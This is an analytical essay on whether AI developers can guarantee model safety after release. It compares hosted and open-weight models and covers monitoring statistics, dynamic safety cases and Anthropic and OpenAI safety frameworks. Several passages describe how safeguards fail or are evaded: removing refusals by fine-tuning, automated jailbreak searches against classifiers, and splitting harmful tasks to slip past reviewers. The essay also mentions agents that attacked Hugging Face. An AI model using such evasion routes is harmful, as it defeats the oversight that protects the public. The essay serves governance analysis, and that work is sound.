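The main argument for placing duties on developers is that they can act before anyone else has a copy of the model. They are also few, and they have the money and expertise for difficult tests. Özcan and colleagues propose that a developer should release a model more openly only as it demonstrates that doing so is safe. They object that one company can now publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A common standard would make these decisions depend less on how much risk each company will accept.

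Developers of open models can reply that this makes them answer for strangers' choices. Requiring a guarantee that covers every future modification would in practice ban open release, because nobody knows how to provide one. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can limit in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model, and they doubt that one will appear soon. But it is reasonable to ask developers to test the modifications that are almost certain to happen, starting with the removal of refusals, which costs very little to try.

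Whoever modifies a model knows things about it that the developer cannot. The bank knows what it will use Tern for and which records it trained on, and if it downloaded the weights, only the bank has the modified model. Hacker and Holweg therefore propose that the developer test the original model under general conditions and document the known risks, and that the customer test the altered version in the setting where people will use it. They would give small companies simpler procedures but keep them liable for harm.

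Such a duty would do some good because many businesses accidentally damage a model's refusals. It would do little about people who remove them on purpose, often under a pseudonym. Legislators could also regulate the sites that host models, which are easier to find. They could require these sites to act on reports of models built for a specific crime, and to make uploaders state whether they have altered a model's refusals. Some uploaders would move to other sites, but businesses would at least know what they were downloading. This matters because further safety training does not reliably repair a model whose refusals have been removed.

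A compute threshold is a poor way to assign these smaller duties. A business could run a few hundred harmful requests through the original and altered models in an afternoon, so the law could require this test of anyone who sells a fine-tuned model, even if the fine-tuning took only minutes.

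## Can a developer guarantee safety after release?

Liability rules decide who pays after a model has caused harm. Customers and governments would rather know beforehand that it won't cause any. A full guarantee would have to hold whatever other people did with the model, so the developer would be promising that harm H stays below rate p with no conditions on access. The argument that no developer can promise this has five premises:

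1. The developer's evidence covers only the system it tested.
2. After release, other people can alter the system or use it in new ways.
3. There are too many possible changes to test, and an attacker can choose among them.
4. No known safeguard withstands them all.
5. Repairs do not reach every copy in time.

The conclusion is about what a developer can show, not whether the model is in fact safe. A reader commenting on *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of a metal rod in a car. Most people would say the car is as safe with a rod that meets a safety standard as with an identical rod in a world that has no standard. But the commenter thinks using the rod without the standard would be "quite dumb". Similarly, a released model might never hurt anyone even though its developer had no good grounds for promising that.

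### Evidence about one system

Every test is done on particular weights, running in particular software, with particular inputs. A company that hosts Tern, the hypothetical assistant, runs both the tested system and the released one, so it can keep them almost identical. It will eventually want to change Tern, but it can repeat the tests first. A company that publishes Tern's weights chooses the software and instructions for its tests, but people who download the model don't have to use the same ones, so the system it tested may never run anywhere else.

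A developer can gather more evidence about safety by testing altered versions of its model before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The results apply to those versions, and to others only as far as they are similar.

People have already made thousands of altered copies of open-weight models. With a hosted model, outsiders can usually change only its inputs and the tools it uses. In the formula for r, they control q, the mix of requests, but not h, the model's own tendency to give harmful answers. Exceptions include hosted fine-tuning and theft of the weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, recommends that developers consider stolen weights as well as misuse of their products. A thief who copied Tern's weights would in effect have an open-weight model, without the classifiers, monitoring or account bans.

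### Three thousand tests without a failure

Suppose Tern's developer draws 3,000 requests at random from the kinds it expects, and Tern handles every one safely. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰.

The developer can reject, with 95 per cent confidence, any value of p that makes this chance smaller than 5 per cent. Setting the chance equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit of p ≈ 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit after n tests without a failure is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

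A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 still means about 1,000 harmful answers in a million requests. To lower the limit to one in a million, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure. A single failure among the 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 1 in 630.

The tests also have to be independent. If the developer wrote 30 questions and reworded each of them 100 times, and Tern always treated the rewordings of a question alike, the developer would in effect have run only 30 tests. The limit would then be nearly 1 in 10.

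The bound applies only while people use Tern as the testers expected. For example, suppose Tern always gives a harmful answer to one type of request, which makes up 1 in 10,000 requests in normal use. There is a 74 per cent chance that the 3,000 tests include no such request. In normal use, this type produces 100 harmful answers per million requests, well within the bound. If someone then describes it on a popular forum and its share rises to 1 in 100, it produces 10,000 harmful answers per million requests, ten times the bound, although the model has not changed. An attacker who sends only requests of this type gets a harmful answer every time.

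More random tests are therefore a poor defence against someone who is looking for failures. The developer has to look for them too, but it can't test every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of just ten tokens. Almost all of them are gibberish, so a clever search can find failures far more efficiently than that number suggests.

The best recent evidence for this comes from Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), a public list of safety goals. Anthropic built an automated system that attacks its classifiers for biological weapons, and compared it with outsiders who had attacked the same classifiers for rewards. In 24 comparisons, covering eight questions on each of three generations of classifier, the system beat the best human submission 23 times and matched it once. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the outsiders had weeks to months.

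A developer with such a system can search about as hard as its paid testers do, and can repeat the search whenever it changes a classifier. But Anthropic itself judged how the two compare, and it has not yet published the details. When it set this goal in February 2026, it warned that it might later face attackers more sophisticated than its existing tests could simulate, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). Some of those attackers could automate their own searches.

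An attacker searching for a way around a hosted model's safeguards has to use the provider's service, where the provider can notice a long run of suspicious requests and ban the account. Someone who has downloaded a model can search privately for months, trying different training examples and settings as well as prompts. The developer therefore has far more to test and cannot see an attack develop.

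### Safeguards that might fail and repairs that might be late

Strong evidence indicates that no known safeguard for open-weight models withstands every change. Every model in TamperBench became harmful under at least one attack, and the models trained on filtered data in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous facts supplied in the prompt.

The evidence about hosted models is more mixed. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it had examined by December 2025, but none appears to have become public for Fable 5. Its classifiers may withstand every future attack, but nobody can show in advance that they will, which is enough to rule out a guarantee. Anthropic expects its safeguards to keep people without specialist training from becoming significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but acknowledges that it "cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape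 with continually adaptive attackers".

The last premise separates the two kinds of model most clearly. A provider can repair a hosted model for every user at once, so the only question is whether it does so in time. If a jailbreak produces harmful answers at a rate of v a day, the number produced before the repair is

v · (t₁ + t₂),

where t₁ is the time it takes the provider to notice and t₂ the time it then takes to stop the jailbreak. With v at 4, ten days to notice and five days to train a new classifier, there are 60 harmful answers. If the provider instead blocks the whole subject as soon as it notices, there are 40, and only faster detection can reduce that number further.

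Faster detection takes more computing power. The monitoring OpenAI introduced after its agents attacked Hugging Face uses about 20 per cent more, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* says OpenAI designed the system to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The 30 minutes start at detection, so the target doesn't limit how long an attack can go undetected.

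For an open-weight model with a dangerous ability, all five premises hold, so the conclusion follows. For the same reasons, the provider of a hosted model can't guarantee that nothing will ever go wrong, but it could still keep a promise that failures will be rare and short, because it can see them and act.

### Whether safety belongs to the model

A common objection is that developers should never have offered the guarantee. In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that people in AI wrongly treat safety as something a model has or lacks. They blame this assumption for several habits, including trying to repair fragile safety training and looking for a compute threshold above which a model becomes risky. They compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

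Whether a model's output is harmful can depend on the setting. Suppose someone asks Tern to write a polite message telling staff to confirm their passwords on a linked page. The message is routine if the link leads to the company's own page, but part of a fraud if it leads to a copy run by a thief. Tern can't check where the link leads, so training can't make it refuse only the fraudulent requests. The company's email filter is in a better position to stop the fraud.

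Narayanan and Kapoor's view fits the way engineers already write safety cases, which always name a use and a setting. It also supports the conclusion that developers cannot guarantee safety, because a developer can't promise something that depends on a setting it doesn't control. But their view makes this conclusion less worrying, since nobody expects a laptop maker to guarantee that its customers won't commit fraud.

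Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some protections belong in the model and others in the system or the place where people use it, and that blanket statements in either direction are unhelpful. Where a protection belongs depends partly on the kind of harm. In the email example, the model adds only fluent prose, and whether the email does harm depends on the setting. A model that can find the mistake in a failed attempt to grow a pathogen gives its user scarce expertise, which helps much the same in any laboratory. A laptop by itself provides no such expertise, so the comparison with computers is weaker for weapons than for fraud.

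The objection is also less reassuring for open-weight models, whose developers keep no control over the system or the setting. Any protection outside the model has to come from other people, such as companies that sell laboratory supplies. Their precautions may work well, but the developer can't include them in its own guarantee.

### Harm that people could do anyway

Some defenders of open release would count only the risk that a model adds. A developer could then assume that someone will remove all its safeguards, and show that the stripped model would still give people little they couldn't get elsewhere. It wouldn't have to prove that the safeguards will hold.

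New tools tend to weaken a claim that a model is harmless, because they can make the model more capable. A claim that the model adds little risk often becomes easier to defend over time, because other developers release better models and the old one matters less. But that claim could remain true every year while the total danger grew.

Anthropic's policy deals with part of this problem. The company promises to say when it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. If a decision to go ahead rests largely on how much risk the model adds, the chief executive, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust (an oversight body) must all approve the Risk Report.

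### Aircraft and medicines

Other industries release dangerous products without unconditional guarantees, and most people accept this. Regulators certify an aircraft for stated weights, speeds and altitudes, and approve a medicine for stated conditions and doses. They keep monitoring products after release because earlier tests miss rare problems. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has a 74 per cent chance of missing it entirely (the calculation is the same as for Tern's rare requests). Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a long trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. In 2019 regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes killed 346 people.

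A hosted model could have similar arrangements, with stated conditions of use, monitoring, and someone able to stop the service. Open weights fit the comparison badly because they lack similar controls. Anyone who makes a major change to a certified aircraft needs separate approval, and a regulator can ground every aircraft of a type. Publishing weights is more like publishing a drug's recipe, because a recall would then reach only the pills made by the original company.

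A second difference, which affects hosted models too, is that people deliberately search for jailbreaks, while side effects harm patients without anyone intending it. Aviation also has attackers, but an aircraft's safety certificate doesn't guarantee that nobody will hijack it, and airports handle that danger separately by screening passengers. The comparison therefore works better for accidents, such as a customer's fine-tuning causing emergent misalignment, than for deliberate misuse.

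In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It says that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power is hard because unexpected complexity emerges at each new level of ability. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Korzekwa (2023) complained that many policy proposals ignore the technical and strategic realities of building powerful AI safely.

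### A model that lacks the ability

A model that can't do a dangerous task needs no safeguard against it. If Tern knows no virology, neither removing its refusals nor jailbreaking it will give it that knowledge. This is the best answer to the claim that no safeguard withstands every change, and it applies to open-weight models too.

The developer still has to show that the ability is missing and that nobody can cheaply add it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets new laws, treats a single round of capability tests as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling". OpenAI's reason is that better agent software and ways of drawing out abilities keep appearing.

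Anthropic has had trouble establishing a safety margin, the obvious remedy. An early version of its policy called for a sixfold buffer in the scale of its models. In an October 2024 review, available on the policy's history page (Anthropic, 2026), the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish that buffer. It said it could not predict such margins with confidence using its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions.

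The claim that a model is unable to do dangerous tasks holds least often for the most capable models. OpenAI warned in August 2026 that Astra might reach the highest threshold for cyber abilities in its framework, and classed the model at that level in September. A small model can still be incapable of the same tasks, and that inability is a better basis for releasing it openly than any refusal training.

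### Promises with conditions

A developer that gives up the full guarantee can still make narrower, conditional promises. Tern's developer might promise: "While we host version 4 with its classifiers running, fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations over the next six months will produce working ransomware." Such a promise is useful only if outsiders can check whether its conditions hold. Its usefulness also depends on who can break those conditions. Tern's developer controls whether the classifiers run, but a promise that holds "provided that users obey the terms of service" does not protect against users who intend harm. For an open-weight model, "provided that nobody removes the refusals" is equally useless, because somebody usually removes them within days.

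Evidence that arrives after release can also change the safety argument. In a dynamic safety case, the developer splits the argument into separate claims and decides in advance which observations would cast doubt on each. If one of these occurs, the developer reviews the claim and restricts the model until the claim has been tested again.

Suppose Tern's staff read 50,000 randomly chosen conversations a week and recognise every failure. If the true failure rate is exactly the promised limit of 1 in 100,000, they will find one failure every two weeks on average. The developer decides to reopen the claim whenever they find three or more in a week.

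| True failure rate | Average failures found per week | Chance of three or more in a week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | 1.4% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 1 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 88% |

A tenfold increase would almost certainly be detected within two weeks, but a doubling could easily go unnoticed for months. A lower trigger would detect the doubling sooner but cause more false alarms. Real reviewers also miss some failures, especially if an attacker has split a harmful task into innocent-looking parts, so the true delays would be longer.

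None of this works for downloaded copies, because the developer never sees their conversations. The developer can still revise its safety argument when outsiders publish a new attack, but it cannot recall the model.

A provider can also promise how quickly it will act. Deadlines are easier to set for containing a failure than for repairing it, because repair is partly research and nobody knows beforehand how long a new classifier will take to train and test. A provider can contain a failure within hours by blocking a subject, sending requests to a weaker model or switching the service off. These measures also affect honest customers, which gives the provider a commercial reason to hesitate. It could therefore state in advance how severe a failure must be before it acts, perhaps using the scale that Anthropic and its partners have started to draft.

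The promise described earlier suits open weights best. It covers the worst version of the model that testers could make with a stated budget and the methods known on a stated date. It remains true as a report of what they tried, even after it becomes a poor guide to what people can do. It would be more convincing if the developer published its danger threshold before testing and let outsiders choose some of the attacks.

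### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise

The two companies' frameworks include parts of these narrower promises. Anthropic promises to keep classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers on models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. It also promises to publish a Risk Report covering all its public models every three to six months. It will either keep its protections consistent with the descriptions in earlier reports or report noteworthy differences, usually in the next report. The contents page of one Anthropic report lists a section on changes to the company's protections since the previous report.

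OpenAI promises to record why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". This is close to the central idea of a dynamic safety case. The company also promises to monitor models after release, investigate incidents and address their root causes. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a summary from a trade website, adds that under EU rules OpenAI will reconsider its reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

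| After release | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of safeguards | At least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers | Strong enough to keep risk at a level it considers acceptable |
| Regular review | Risk Report every three to six months | At least every six months, according to Blockport |
| Reasons for an earlier review | A new model that is significantly more capable or poses significantly more risk | Further training that changes abilities, or new connections that raise risk, according to Blockport |
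| Deadline for repairs | None in its policy | None in its section on incidents |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's leadership, advised by an internal safety group |

Anthropic's reasons for an early review all concern new models, so a jailbreak that made an existing model much more dangerous would not by itself require the company to publish a new analysis before the next Risk Report, which could be months away. It might well publish one anyway, as it did after the Amazon finding. OpenAI's reasons come closer to covering the ways a released model changes, though Blockport's summary is a weak source for the exact wording.

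Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises a maximum failure rate. Anthropic says in its roadmap that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, argues that the safeguards sections in the 2025 version of OpenAI's main safety framework generally leave out the level of assurance, so it "isn't much of a commitment". A maximum would be hard to justify because the failure rate depends so much on who attacks. But companies could at least publish how often their safeguards failed in testing, against which attacks and after how many attempts, and then repeat the same tests after release.

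The plans for repair are similarly open-ended. In October 2024 Anthropic described a rapid-response process in which it would retrain its classifiers on newly discovered jailbreaks. If a repair was not ready, it would reinforce the model's limits by changing its instructions, which would be a weak substitute. The company called the whole description non-binding.

Both frameworks also concentrate on very large harms. Anthropic's covers catastrophic risks, and OpenAI's focuses on severe harm, such as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in losses. Anthropic deals with other harms in separate policies. A customer would learn little from such a promise about whether Tern will help someone defraud a pensioner.

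The companies can also change their promises. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The company has to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, so users may get no advance notice. The policy once committed Anthropic to reducing risk to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. In its April 2025 announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

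*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, concluded that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow. It added that the effect would depend on how Anthropic applied the new policy and how its competitors reacted. Zvi Mowshowitz was more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He described flexibility as the policy's basic design principle and said that the change had broken promises that many people had relied on. Both points are reasonable, since a promise that a company would abandon under pressure gives false comfort, and customers can't plan much around one that the company can rewrite at any time.

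OpenAI is also changing its rules, and said in August 2026 that it was revising its Preparedness Framework. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that OpenAI's September guidelines for safety cases cover one stage of training and leave out deployment. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before each stage, including public release, and monitoring across most settings in which people use its leading models. That monitoring depends on OpenAI running the models, so the company has to rely on outside reports for downloaded copies of gpt-oss.
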